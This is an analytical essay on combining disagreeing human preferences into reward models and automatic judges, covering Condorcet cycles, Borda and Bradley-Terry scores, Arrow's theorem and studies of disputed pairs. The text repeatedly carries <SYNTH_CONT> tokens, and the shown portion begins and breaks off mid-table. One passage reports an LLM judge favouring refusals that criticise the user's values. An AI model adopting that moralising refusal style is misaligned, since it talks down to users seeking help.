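| A (brief) | 40 | 65 |
| B (warm) | 35 | 75 |
| C (formal) | 25 | 60 |

Each note is acceptable to a majority, but no note is the first choice of a majority. The brief note is ranked first most often, and the warm note is accepted most often. If the assistant could send only one note, sending B would leave 25 people with a note they reject. Offering any two of the three would give everyone at least one acceptable note.

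These figures depend on each rater's threshold for accepting a note. If each rater accepted only her favorite, no note would have a majority. If each accepted everything without an error, all three would have 100, and the votes wouldn't help in choosing a style. A threshold can also separate responses that a rater can't tell apart. If the coffee drinker had to accept or reject every cup in Luce's series, he might accept one and reject the next, although he can't taste the difference. Decisions about responses near a rater's threshold are likely to be as unsteady as forced choices between similar responses.

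### The Malaysian study

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected acceptability judgments in Malaysia. They took topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts and had a language model write prompts about culture, language and government. That model and two others each wrote a response to every prompt. The researchers intended one response to agree with the prompt's position, one to disagree and one to take a balanced view, but the models didn't always comply. Participants marked each response as acceptable or not and wrote a short reason. They were told they could accept all three responses or none. In the final data, three of the 20 participants judged the responses to each of the 107 prompts, giving 963 judgments.

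On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three responses were each accepted by two or more raters. Chua and colleagues call the extra responses "hidden consensus," because a method that keeps only the most accepted response would discard them. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence. Either 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed with Sabah and Sarawak, can be a good answer, depending on what the question means.

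The 79% looks like strong evidence that Malaysians share several acceptable answers to most of these questions. But the raters accepted 625 of the 963 responses, or 65%, and that rate alone would produce nearly the same result. Suppose every judgment had a 65% chance of being "acceptable," regardless of the response. The chance that at least two of three raters accept a given response would be

3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³ ≈ 0.72

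and the chance that at least two of the three responses reach this majority would be

3 × 0.72² × 0.28 + 0.72³ ≈ 0.81

Raters who ignored the responses and said yes two times out of three could therefore have produced the headline figure. The result is similar when all three raters must accept a response. Under this stricter rule, 23 prompts (21%) had several accepted responses, compared with about 18%, or 20 prompts, expected from independent judgments. With only 107 prompts, chance could easily explain the difference.

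Chua and colleagues anticipated the objection that their participants accepted responses indiscriminately. For each participant, they calculated the share of accepted responses that also had majority support, and found that it wasn't noticeably lower for people who accepted more. This doesn't answer the objection, because indiscriminate raters would produce the same result. A participant's own vote counts toward the majority, so a response they accept needs a yes from only one of the other two raters. If those two each say yes at random 65% of the time, 88% of the responses the participant accepts will have majority support, regardless of how many they accept.

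Chua and colleagues also report that picking a single winner makes response A seem dominant, with 57 wins against 36 for B and 14 for C, although B received the most acceptances overall (220, against 212 for A and 193 for C). But two or more responses tied for the top count on 44 prompts, and the paper describes the tie-breaking rule only as arbitrary or dependent on the implementation. If ties went to the earlier letter, raters who accepted responses at random 65% of the time would give A about 56 wins, B about 31 and C about 19. Tie-breaking may therefore explain A's lead better than the raters' preferences do. This supports the paper's warning about single winners, but it has little to do with Malaysian culture.

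Careful raters who found most responses acceptable would produce similar totals, so these results don't show that the raters were careless. To distinguish careful raters from careless ones using the ratings alone, the researchers could have included some plainly bad responses to see whether participants rejected them, or collected enough votes on each response to see whether acceptance rates differed by more than chance.

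The claim that the discarded answers reflect coherent views therefore rests on the reasons participants wrote. Chua and colleagues paraphrase reasons for four prompts. In one, about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted a response with practical advice. Two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations, because they found it balanced and its options realistic. In another, about a village proverb, raters accepted a response that read the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than a personal insult. These reasons refer to the content of the responses, which random approval wouldn't explain.

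However, the researchers chose the four cases as illustrations and don't report how often the other reasons were equally specific. Since participants had to give a reason for every judgment, someone could classify all 963 reasons without knowing which responses had won. That would show whether people usually accepted a second answer because it had a merit of its own or just because they saw nothing wrong with it.

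Even a favorable result would be evidence only about values. The prompts deal with matters such as religion, national language and privacy, on which a person may accept two opposing answers because she respects both positions. The study didn't test whether she would also accept both a 50-word and a 350-word answer to the same question.

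## Whether many rankings can be combined into one

Judging notes only as acceptable or not avoids ranking them, but a reward model has to rank them because it gives every note a number. Among the 100 invented raters, 65 prefer the brief note A to the warm note B, 75 prefer B to the formal note C, and 60 prefer C to A. These majorities form a Condorcet cycle, so whichever note is ranked first, there is another that most raters prefer to it.

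Every ranking of the three notes therefore goes against at least one majority. The order A, B, C goes against only the smallest majority, the 60 raters who prefer C to A. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model instead gives scores of about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C, which puts B first.

| Comparison | Raters who hold this preference | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 48% |
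| B over C | 75% | 58% |
| C over A | 60% | 43% |

The model predicts the wrong majority for two of the three pairs. It predicts that 52% of raters prefer B to A, when 35% do. The order A, B, C matches 180 of the 300 pairwise judgments, but the model's order B, A, C matches only 150. The model's average loss is 0.685 per comparison. Giving all three notes the same score would produce a loss of 0.693, and predicting the true split on every pair would produce 0.628, so the model's scores achieve only about an eighth of the possible reduction in loss.

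Still, there is a case for putting B first, since a developer might reasonably want a note that few people dislike. Only 25 raters rank B last, while 35 rank A last and 40 rank C last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule behind the fitted scores favors responses with broad support over ones that divide people. Critics of the rule complain that this rewards blandness.

Preparing the data differently would change the result again. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. Each note would then win one comparison and lose one, so all three would get the same score.

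### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

Note A's Borda score is the average of the 65% who prefer it to B and the 40% who prefer it to C, or 52.5%. B's is 55% and C's is 42.5%. This is the same order as the fitted scores, and the theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues guarantees the match for any two responses a and b:

r(a) > r(b) if and only if Borda(a) > Borda(b)

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of responses equally likely to be compared, and a model that can give each response any score. It also allows a small penalty on large scores. Without one, the score of a response that won every comparison would grow without limit.

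The proof has two steps. At the best fit, no small change to a response's score can reduce the loss. Leaving out the penalty, this means that for every response a,

average over the other responses c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = average over c of the share of raters who prefer a to c

The left side is the average win rate that the model predicts for a, and the right side is a's Borda score. The fit therefore gets every response's average win rate right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. For note A, the model predicts win rates of 48.3% against B and 56.7% against C, which average 52.5%. The true rates, 65% and 40%, have the same average. Because σ rises with the gap between scores, a response with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so ordering responses by score is the same as ordering them by Borda score.

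Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo; Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it. Siththaranjan and colleagues' contribution was to apply the result to hidden context, including differences between raters. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons per prompt, and their scores can't each be set freely, so the theorem describes the goal of training more than the behavior of any particular model.

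The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Suppose 10 of the 40 raters who like note A best falsely rank C, the formal note, above B, the warm one. B's score drops from 55% to 50%, and A wins with 52.5%. If all 40 do it, C, which they like least, wins with 62.5%. Paid contractors have little reason to try this, since they don't see each other's votes and won't use the model much, but an organized group of users who give feedback on a chatbot might try it.

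### Rankings that ignore how much people care

A Borda score depends on where each rater ranks a response, but not on how much the rater likes it. Suppose each response gives each rater some amount of benefit, or utility. A natural goal is then to rank the responses by their average utility.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores give this order under a condition on how each rater's utility for a response deviates from the average. These deviations must be independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response. (They must also be able to nearly cancel, so that even a small difference in average utility affects some votes.) Random slips of judgment might meet this condition, but differences of taste usually won't. A rater who likes a 50-word answer more than most people do will probably also like a 60-word answer more than most, so the deviations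 aren't independent.

They simulated a case that breaks the condition, using responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility was its number. From 0.8 upward, the utility was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability, so the average was still the number. Response 0.9 is better on average than response 0.79, but its Borda score is 50%, compared with 89% for response 0.79, and the fitted scores followed the Borda scores. A reward model trained this way would steer a policy away from responses that half the users love and half find useless.

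The college chatbot from the first section has the same problem. Suppose 80 of its 100 users come from richer families and lose 1 unit of utility each when it mentions the Pell Grant, while the other 20 gain 20 units each. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 3.2 units. If the 20 gained only 2 units each, mentioning it would lower the average by 0.4. The vote is 80 to 20 against mentioning the grant in both cases, so no method that uses only the votes can pick the response with the higher average utility both times.

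Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even with unlimited data, any fixed method that turns such comparisons into scores will fail to rank the responses by average utility for some population. They also warn that average utility is not always a safe goal, because it gives extra weight to people with extreme preferences. One rater with very strong feelings about punctuation could outweigh a dozen who barely notice it.

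Inconsistent raters can reveal more about utility than decisive ones. If people choose at random more often when they care less, the split on a pair contains some information about how much they care. That information is lost if everyone always picks the response they like better. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Gölz and colleagues that bounds the resulting loss in average utility. It assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a rater prefers y to z with probability σ(η × (utility of y − utility of z)), so a larger η means more decisive raters. In the worst case, the ratio of the best possible average utility to the Borda winner's grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². With one comparison per rater, the worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion to η under any rule. Halpern and colleagues suggest collecting more information, such as two comparisons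 per rater or the time each rater takes to answer.

Hidden context can also come from which question raters were asked. Anthropic's preference data combine comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

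| Training data | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both parts was not given the question each rater had been answering, and it scored between the other two models on both measures. In this case developers could have kept the questions apart, because the dataset records them. They can't do that when raters privately interpret "better" in different ways.

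### Near-copies

The Borda score of a response depends on which other responses it is compared with. Suppose the model writes a second version of one of the three notes, changing only a word or two. Assume that raters split evenly between the two versions and rank both the same way against the other notes.

| Notes compared | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Borda score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
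| A, B and C | 52.5% | 55.0% | 42.5% |
| With a near-copy of A | 51.7% | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| With a near-copy of B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 36.7% |
| With a near-copy of C | 48.3% | 61.7% | 45.0% |

Adding a near-copy of B puts A first, although no rater has changed their mind. A beats the copy 65 to 35, while B only ties with it. As the number of near-copies of B grows, A's score approaches 65% and B's approaches 50%.

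This is likely to matter for language models, because they generate the responses that raters compare. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model's responses often repeat a few answers in slightly different words. If a model writes mostly warm notes, the pooled ranking will partly reflect that.

A remedy by Procaccia and colleagues gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others. If B and its near-copy count as half a note each, the fitted scores return to their original values. However, someone has to choose how to measure similarity. A measure based on content would treat all three notes as near-copies, since they all decline the meeting and ask for the minutes. When raters disagree about style, such a measure would merge the responses they want to tell apart.

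### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Changing the voting rule can fix some of these problems, but it can't fix them all. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options and at least two voters, no rule for combining rankings meets all of these conditions:

- It turns every possible set of individual rankings into a complete, consistent ranking.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the combined ranking puts x above y.
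- The combined order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

The Borda count breaks the third condition. When the 10 raters moved the formal note up their ballots, A overtook B even though nobody's reported order of A and B had changed. Majority voting on each pair meets the last three conditions but breaks the first, because it produces a cycle for the notes. A developer who always followed the same rater would meet the first three and break the fourth.

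Arrow's theorem shows that any rule that uses only rankings and must return a ranking will fail for some possible set of rankings, but the raters a developer hires may never produce such a set. If 90 of 100 raters agreed on one order, for example, majority voting would produce that order. The theorem also doesn't imply that all rules are equally bad, and it doesn't cover methods that measure how much people care or that return several acceptable notes.

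### How often majorities form cycles

Whether cycles are a practical problem depends on how often they occur. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair of responses is exactly tied, scores that agree with every majority exist if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They also prove that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three responses, so one only has to check groups of three.

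For three responses, there are six possible rankings. Liu and colleagues generated random mixtures of the six and found that about 6% produced a cycle. For n responses and at least three raters, they prove that

chance of at least one cycle ≥ 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Cycles therefore become almost certain as the number of responses grows. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, cite this as a result about a growing number of annotators, which is a mistake.

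The proof assumes that each rater independently draws a ranking at random. In the simpler version, all rankings are equally likely. Three raters who rank three responses this way produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%. Nine responses contain 84 groups of three, so on average about 4.7 of the groups would be cyclic. But real raters don't choose rankings like this, since almost all of them would put a response full of errors near the bottom.

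In Liu and colleagues' more general version, the Luce model, some responses can be more popular than others. As in the Plackett-Luce model, each ranking is built from a series of weighted picks. Majorities in this population never form a cycle, however, because every majority favors the response with the higher weight. For example, 60% of people prefer a response with weight 3 to one with weight 2.

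Under the Luce model, cycles come from having too few raters. The majority of a three-person panel would disagree with a 60% majority of the population about 35% of the time, compared with about 2% for a panel of 101. Adding raters would eventually remove the cycles from any given set of responses with unequal weights. The theorem is a good reason for caution when a few raters rank many similar responses. It is less relevant to conflicts of taste like the one over the three notes, where more raters from the same population would make the cycle clearer.

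A cycle also doesn't always affect the top of the ranking. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the votes. Under the same random models, they prove that such an overall winner becomes rare as responses are added. With three raters and n responses, its probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. They see this rarity as an argument for training policies that randomize among several responses.

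Measured rates of cycles would be more convincing than random models. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) say in *REBEL* that their training algorithm can handle "the intransitive preferences we frequently see in practice," and Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study that found cycles in real data. These remarks don't establish how often cycles occur among responses to ordinary prompts. To measure that, researchers would need several raters to compare all three pairs in many groups of three responses. They would also have to compare the rate with chance, since three raters with no shared preferences would produce cycles 5.6% of the time. A dataset with only one pair per prompt can't contain a cycle.

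### When a model can't score each response freely

Even without a cycle, the fitted scores can contradict majority preferences. Suppose 60 raters rank the notes A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, so the majority order is A, B, C. But the Borda scores are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first. B's unanimous win over C raises its score, although C has no chance of winning. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this can happen even when every majority favors the response with the higher average utility.

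Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, judge methods by two requirements:

- **Pareto optimality.** If every rater prefers x to y, the result ranks x above y.
- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If the majorities form an order and the model is able to represent it, the result is that order.

The Borda count meets the first requirement but not the second, as the example shows. Ge and colleagues then consider a reward model that scores each response by a weighted sum of its features, such as length or warmth. Training can change the weights, but it can't adjust one response's score independently of the others. They prove that the Bradley-Terry model can fail both requirements under this restriction. It can rank y above x even when every rater prefers x and a weighted sum fits each rater's ranking perfectly.

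Halpern and colleagues explain that training fits one set of weights to all the comparisons together. The features that separate x from y may matter little for the rest of the data, so the other comparisons determine their weights, and the resulting ranking can contradict the unanimous preference. The proof uses responses and features built for the purpose, so it shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common. Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that meets both requirements for the same kind of model, so the restriction to weighted sums doesn't fully explain the failures.

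Dong and colleagues study how finely a reward model should distinguish between responses. They divide its avoidable loss into two parts. Embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. Agreement cost comes from votes that no set of scores can fit, even among responses that the model can tell apart. A model that makes finer distinctions has less embedding loss but may have more agreement cost, because those distinctions can reveal hidden cycles in the votes.

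Suppose a reward model's only input is whether a note has fewer than 15 words. Note A has 11 words, B has 21 and C has 27, so the model must give B and C the same score. On average, 52.5% of raters prefer A to a longer note. Two scores can fit that figure exactly, so all of the model's avoidable loss, about 0.065 per comparison, is embedding loss. A model that can distinguish all three notes has no embedding loss, but no set of scores can reproduce the cycle in the raters' preferences. Its best scores leave an avoidable loss of about 0.058, all of it agreement cost.

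The second model is still slightly better, although its agreement cost is higher. With unlimited data and perfect training, extra detail cannot raise the lowest possible total loss, because the model could leave it unused. Dong and colleagues tested their idea on simulated preferences, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, and report that the total loss was often lowest at a medium level of detail. Something other than the cycles themselves, such as imperfect fitting or limits on the scores, must account for that.

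Their results on real data don't measure how common cycles are, either, because votes without a cycle can also add to the agreement cost. Suppose 60% of raters prefer x to y, 60% prefer y to z, and 60% prefer x to z. These votes contain no cycle, but the Bradley-Terry model can't fit them, because under the model the first two percentages imply that 69% prefer x to z.

### Preferences that lie along a line

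Pooling has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. It can also work when raters disagree in an orderly way. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles can't occur if the options lie along a line and each voter has one ideal point on it and likes options less the further they are from that point in either direction. With an odd number of voters and no individual ties, the median voter's ideal point beats every other option.

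Suppose five raters want answers of 50, 80, 150, 300 and 400 words. The median is 150. The raters who want 150, 300 and 400 words all prefer 150 to any shorter answer, and those who want 50, 80 and 150 all prefer it to any longer one, so it wins every comparison by at least three votes to two. If raters prefer whichever length is closer to their ideal, the majorities form the order 150, 80, 50, 300, 400, which is the median rater's own ranking.

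Black's theorem is about majority voting, however, and the Bradley-Terry model follows the Borda count. The two can differ even here.

| Answer length | Majority comparisons won | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| 150 words | 4 of 4 | 60% |
| 80 words | 3 of 4 | 60% |
| 50 words | 2 of 4 | 45% |
| 300 words | 1 of 4 | 50% |
| 400 words | 0 of 4 | 35% |

The fitted scores would tie the 80-word and 150-word answers, and would rank the 300-word answer above the 50-word one, although three of the five raters have the opposite preference. Adding a 70-word answer would break the tie in favor of the 80-word answer, by 64% to 60%, because it beats the new answer by more votes than the 150-word answer does. These scores don't reliably identify the median, so a developer who wants it needs a different method.

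As a single choice, the median of 150 words has the smallest total distance from the five raters' ideals, at 570 words, compared with 616 for the mean of 196 words. The median is also hard to manipulate. If the rater who wants 400 words claimed to want 4,000, the mean would rise to 916 words but the median would stay at 150.

Many disagreements about length may follow this pattern, but some won't. Someone might want either a one-line answer or a full explanation and dislike anything in between. Disagreements that involve several qualities are even harder to fit to the pattern. With three options on a line, nobody whose preferences fit Black's condition can rank the middle one last. But each of the three notes is the last choice of some raters, so no arrangement of the notes on a line fits every rater. The formal note is the longest, but the 25 raters who like it best prefer the 11-word note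 to the 21-word one, so they must care about something besides length, perhaps tone.

Even when Black's theorem applies, the winning length of 150 words is the ideal of only one of the five raters. The rater who wanted 50 words gets three times as many, and the one who wanted 400 gets fewer than half. A developer who has to choose one default for unknown users can still defend 150 words as a fair compromise.

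## How reward models and automatic judges treat disputed pairs

During training, a reward model scores the policy's responses in place of the raters, so nobody sees the raters' disagreement, whereas someone who picks 150 words as a default has at least seen that raters want different lengths. Developers also use language models as judges, showing a model two responses and asking which is better, often to compare whole systems on a benchmark. If the reward model or judge treats a disputed pair like an agreed one, the raters' disagreement has no effect on training or evaluation.

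When raters split evenly over two responses, a scorer could give both similar scores, so that training doesn't strongly favor either. But the scores would also be similar if the raters were indifferent. A developer might want the assistant to offer both responses when raters disagree, but wouldn't care which one it sends when they are indifferent. To distinguish these cases, a scorer has to output how much opinions vary as well as their average.

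### Score gaps on agreed and disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. They trained some on only the majority's choice for each pair and others on every rater's label, then tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. For the Bradley-Terry models, they measured confidence, the predicted probability that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring response, which can't fall below 50%.

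Training a reward model on all raters' labels, instead of only the majority label, lowers its confidence on agreed pairs as well as on ties. On MultiPref pairs where no rater opposed the majority's choice, average confidence fell from 79% to 67%. On pairs that most raters called a tie, it fell from 66% to 58%. Zhang and colleagues found that, with both kinds of training, the gaps between the two responses' scores were similar on disputed and agreed pairs.

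They also trained models to predict HelpSteer2's scores from 1 to 5 directly. The version trained on pooled labels gave these results:

| HelpSteer2 pairs | Average gap between predicted scores |
|---|---|
| Raters agree on a favorite | 1.57 |
| Most raters call a tie | 0.86 |
| Preferences diverge | 1.22 |
| Raters have significant and opposite preferences | 1.34 |

Here the gap for diverging pairs falls about halfway between the gaps for agreed pairs and ties. Oddly, the gap is larger for the most sharply disputed pairs.

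Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a small gap between two responses' rewards could warn a developer that people would disagree. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a pair on which raters hold significant and opposite preferences has a smaller gap than a pair on which they agree. Random guessing would give 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. Training on all labels didn't help, with scores of 0.438 and 0.489.

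These scores are below 0.5, but they don't show that disputed pairs have larger gaps. If sharp disputes are as common in the test sets as in the full datasets, the two test sets contain about 55 and 75 of them, and chance could easily shift the scores by 0.07 or 0.08. It is safer to conclude that the gap carried almost no information about disagreement.

One likely reason is that people strongly prefer opposite responses when the two differ visibly, like the 356-word and 53-word answers about the necklace. A reward model that has learned a general preference for detail will score such answers far apart. Larger models may have the same problem. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading reward model at the time, had an average confidence of 84% on MultiPref's agreed pairs and 76% on its ties.

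Some confidence on disputed pairs is justified. A pair can count as diverging when raters split three to one, and a prediction of 75% would describe that split correctly. But the models are wrong to be about as confident on disputed pairs as on pairs where nobody disagrees.

### A language model as judge

Zhang and colleagues also tested a language model as a judge, using the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from Chatbot Arena data. The judge could pick a winner or call a tie.

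| Pairs | Judge names a winner, MultiPref | Judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on a favorite | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most raters call a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Preferences diverge | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Raters have significant and opposite preferences | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge called ties more often when the raters did, so it was not simply reluctant to call them. But on MultiPref it named a winner about as often for disputed pairs as for agreed ones. On HelpSteer2 it named a winner 7 percentage points less often for disputed pairs. If the judge saw the same 500 pairs as the reward models, only about 120 of them were disputed, and the 7-point difference could be due to chance. There was no difference for the sharpest disputes.

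Whether an automatic judge should pick a winner when raters disagree depends on what it is used for. If it is meant to predict the majority's choice, it should pick a winner when raters split three to one. A benchmark, however, combines many verdicts to rank models, so a judge that always favors the same side of a recurring dispute lowers the rank of any model that consistently responds the other way.

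Zhang and colleagues found such patterns in the judge's choices when raters disagreed about refusals, using MultiPref prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Responses that complied won 68% of the time and lost 18%. When both responses refused, the judge favored refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help (77% wins, 12% losses) and disfavored those that plainly said the model couldn't comply (22% wins, 71% losses). It also favored refusals that criticized the user's request or values (65% wins, 25% losses), though many people would want it to disfavor them.

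A similar preference appeared for unclear prompts. When scoring responses individually out of 10, the judge gave an average of 8.48 to those that answered several readings of the prompt and 6.94 to those that asked the user which reading they meant. Both approaches can be reasonable, and a clarifying question may suit a user better than answers to readings they didn't intend.

To see whether this affects an existing benchmark, the researchers ranked the prompts in WildBench, which come from real users, by how divisive the responses of five leading models were likely to be, and read the top 50. For 21 of these prompts, one response complied and another refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the compliant one every time. Another 8 prompts were unclear. A model asked for clarification on 6 of those, and the judge preferred another response in 5 cases.

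Zhang and colleagues recommend leaving divisive prompts out of general capability tests. That seems sensible for measuring skill, but a developer would then need another way to examine how a model refuses or asks questions. Their sample also doesn't show how well the ranking finds divisive prompts, which would require reading 50 random prompts for comparison.

### Do scores follow people less well when people disagree?

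Jiang and colleagues compared the average judgments of their 25 raters per item with scores from six reward models, four judge setups (including GPT-4o) and 56 ordinary language models. The language models' scores were derived from perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is under a model. Correlations with the human averages fell when the researchers kept only responses of similar quality or only disputed ones. For example, the correlation for GPT-4o's overall scores fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on the 60% of pairs that raters most often called similar.

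Jiang and colleagues infer that the scorers are poorly calibrated where people disagree. But selecting disputed pairs would weaken the correlations even if the scorers worked equally well on all pairs. Their measure of disagreement can be rewritten as

disagreement = 1/2 − |votes for first response − votes for second| / (2 × all votes)

The most disputed pairs are those with the narrowest vote margins, where the average preference is close to zero. The human averages vary so little among these pairs that any scorer will have trouble predicting the differences, just as height predicts weight poorly among people of nearly the same height.

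A standard formula estimates the effect of such a restricted range:

expected correlation = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the full set, and u is the standard deviation of the human averages in the subset divided by their standard deviation in the full set. If the averages follow a bell curve, keeping the 65% closest to zero gives a u of about 0.51. The last column below shows the formula applied to Jiang and colleagues' results.

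| Source of the scores | All 500 pairs | Most disputed 325 pairs | Expected from selection alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| INF-ORM 70B reward model | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Nemotron 70B reward model | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Tulu 3 70B, perplexity | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

A correlation based on 325 pairs has a standard error of about 0.055, so selection and chance could account for all four drops. The correlations for the three reward models fell slightly more than expected, though, which may be a sign of a real weakness. Selection also narrows the range of average ratings for single responses. An average near 1 or 5 requires most raters to agree, so the most disputed responses have averages near the middle of the scale. The smallest subset of disputed responses, the top 2%, contains only 15.

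Correlation is also the wrong way to test Jiang and colleagues' main concern, that reward models give very different scores to responses people like equally, because multiplying every score by 10 would make the gaps ten times larger without changing the correlation. Zhang and colleagues compare the gaps themselves, which addresses the concern more directly.

Across all 500 pairs, perplexity scores from each of the 56 language models correlated better with people's preferences than scores from five of the six reward models did. Restricted range can't explain this difference, because all the models scored the same pairs.

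### Newer judges

Zhang and colleagues' reward models date from 2024. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) suggests that newer models respond to human disagreement when they have a suitable way to express doubt. Three people and a set of language models answered questions about court cases, and the models chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often on questions that divided the people. However, most of the models also chose it often when a person had given a definite answer, so it wasn't a reliable sign that people disagreed. Interpreting a court opinion is also a different task from choosing between two notes.

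Other studies measure how often a judge matches the human majority. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) collected five human labels for each turn of a conversation. The judge's yes-or-no verdicts matched the winning label 80% of the time where three or four people agreed, and 75.5% of the time where only two did. This drop is small next to the fall in agreement among the people, from 0.69 to 0.47, although the paper describes the link between human agreement and the judge's match rate as strong.

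In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which text was more persuasive only 56% of the time, and the judge matched their majority 72% of the time. The judge matched the majority more often where people agreed more strongly, although the correlation was modest (0.30). Neither study shows that judges recognize disputes. Even a judge that confidently picked a winner for every pair would match the majority less often on disputed pairs, where the majority depends more on who happened to vote.

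A tie from an automatic judge doesn't always indicate whether people would split over the pair. The judges in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) compared search results in both orders and often tied a very relevant passage with an unacceptable one. In about 75% of the ties, the model was over 95% confident in both orders even though its two choices contradicted each other. Ties of this kind come from the model's sensitivity to position.

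A developer might instead ask several judges and treat their votes as a sample of opinion. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists verdicts from judges that could call a tie. Its first seven judges, which include DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a Gemma 4 model, never called a tie on the first 15 cases, but they all agreed on only two. A developer using any one of them would not have seen this disagreement.

The variety among automatic judges needn't match the variety among people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. Such a panel carries about as much information as 3.5 independent judges (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)). The dependence was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, even those from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a nine-judge panel is equivalent to about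 two independent judges. These studies measure errors, so they assume a right answer. On questions of taste, models with similar training could share a preference, and a unanimous panel could then hide an even split among people.

The choice of annotators also matters when evaluating a judge. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared judges with separate pools of annotators and found large disagreements between the pools on individual items, which small leaderboards can hide. A judge may closely match one pool's majority because it favors the same kinds of responses as that pool.

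### Rewards as distributions

If one number can't show a split, a reward model can predict two. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a mean-and-variance model that treats a response's reward as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The curve represents how the reward varies with hidden context, such as the rater's identity. It doesn't represent uncertainty from a shortage of data, so more votes won't necessarily narrow it. If the rewards of responses A and B are independent,

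P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability for the choices raters made. Suppose A's mean is 1 higher than B's. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of raters prefer A. If both are 2, it predicts 64%.

Votes on a single pair don't reveal the means and spreads separately. A gap of 4 with standard deviations of 2 also gives 92%, so the model needs many different comparisons to separate the gap from the spread. Because it predicts a majority for whichever response has the higher mean, it can't reproduce the Condorcet cycle among the three notes, however wide the curves are. A second version, the categorical model, assigns a probability to each of several fixed reward values and can represent some cycles.

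Zhang and colleagues changed the mean-and-variance model in two ways. They dropped the assumption that a rater's judgments of two responses are independent, because someone who likes one brief note will probably like a similar one. If ρ is the correlation between the two rewards, then

variance of the difference = σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB

During training, they set ρ to the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant between 0 and 1.

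They also used the strength of each preference. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of at least 0.5 but below 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training fits the predicted share of each answer to its actual share among raters. Suppose the scores of two responses have equal means and standard deviations of 1. If the scores are uncorrelated, the model predicts 28% ties and a significant preference from 14% of raters in each direction. If their correlation is 0.8, it predicts 57% ties and a significant preference from about 1% in each direction. The model can thus represent both real conflict and shared indifference, even though the average difference is zero in both cases.

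To detect disputes, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the two responses' standard deviations from the gap between their means. A low result flags a pair as probably disputed. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a classifier that predicts what share of raters will give a response each score from 1 to 5, and used the predicted chance of extreme scores to detect disputes.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
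|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Original mean-and-variance model | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
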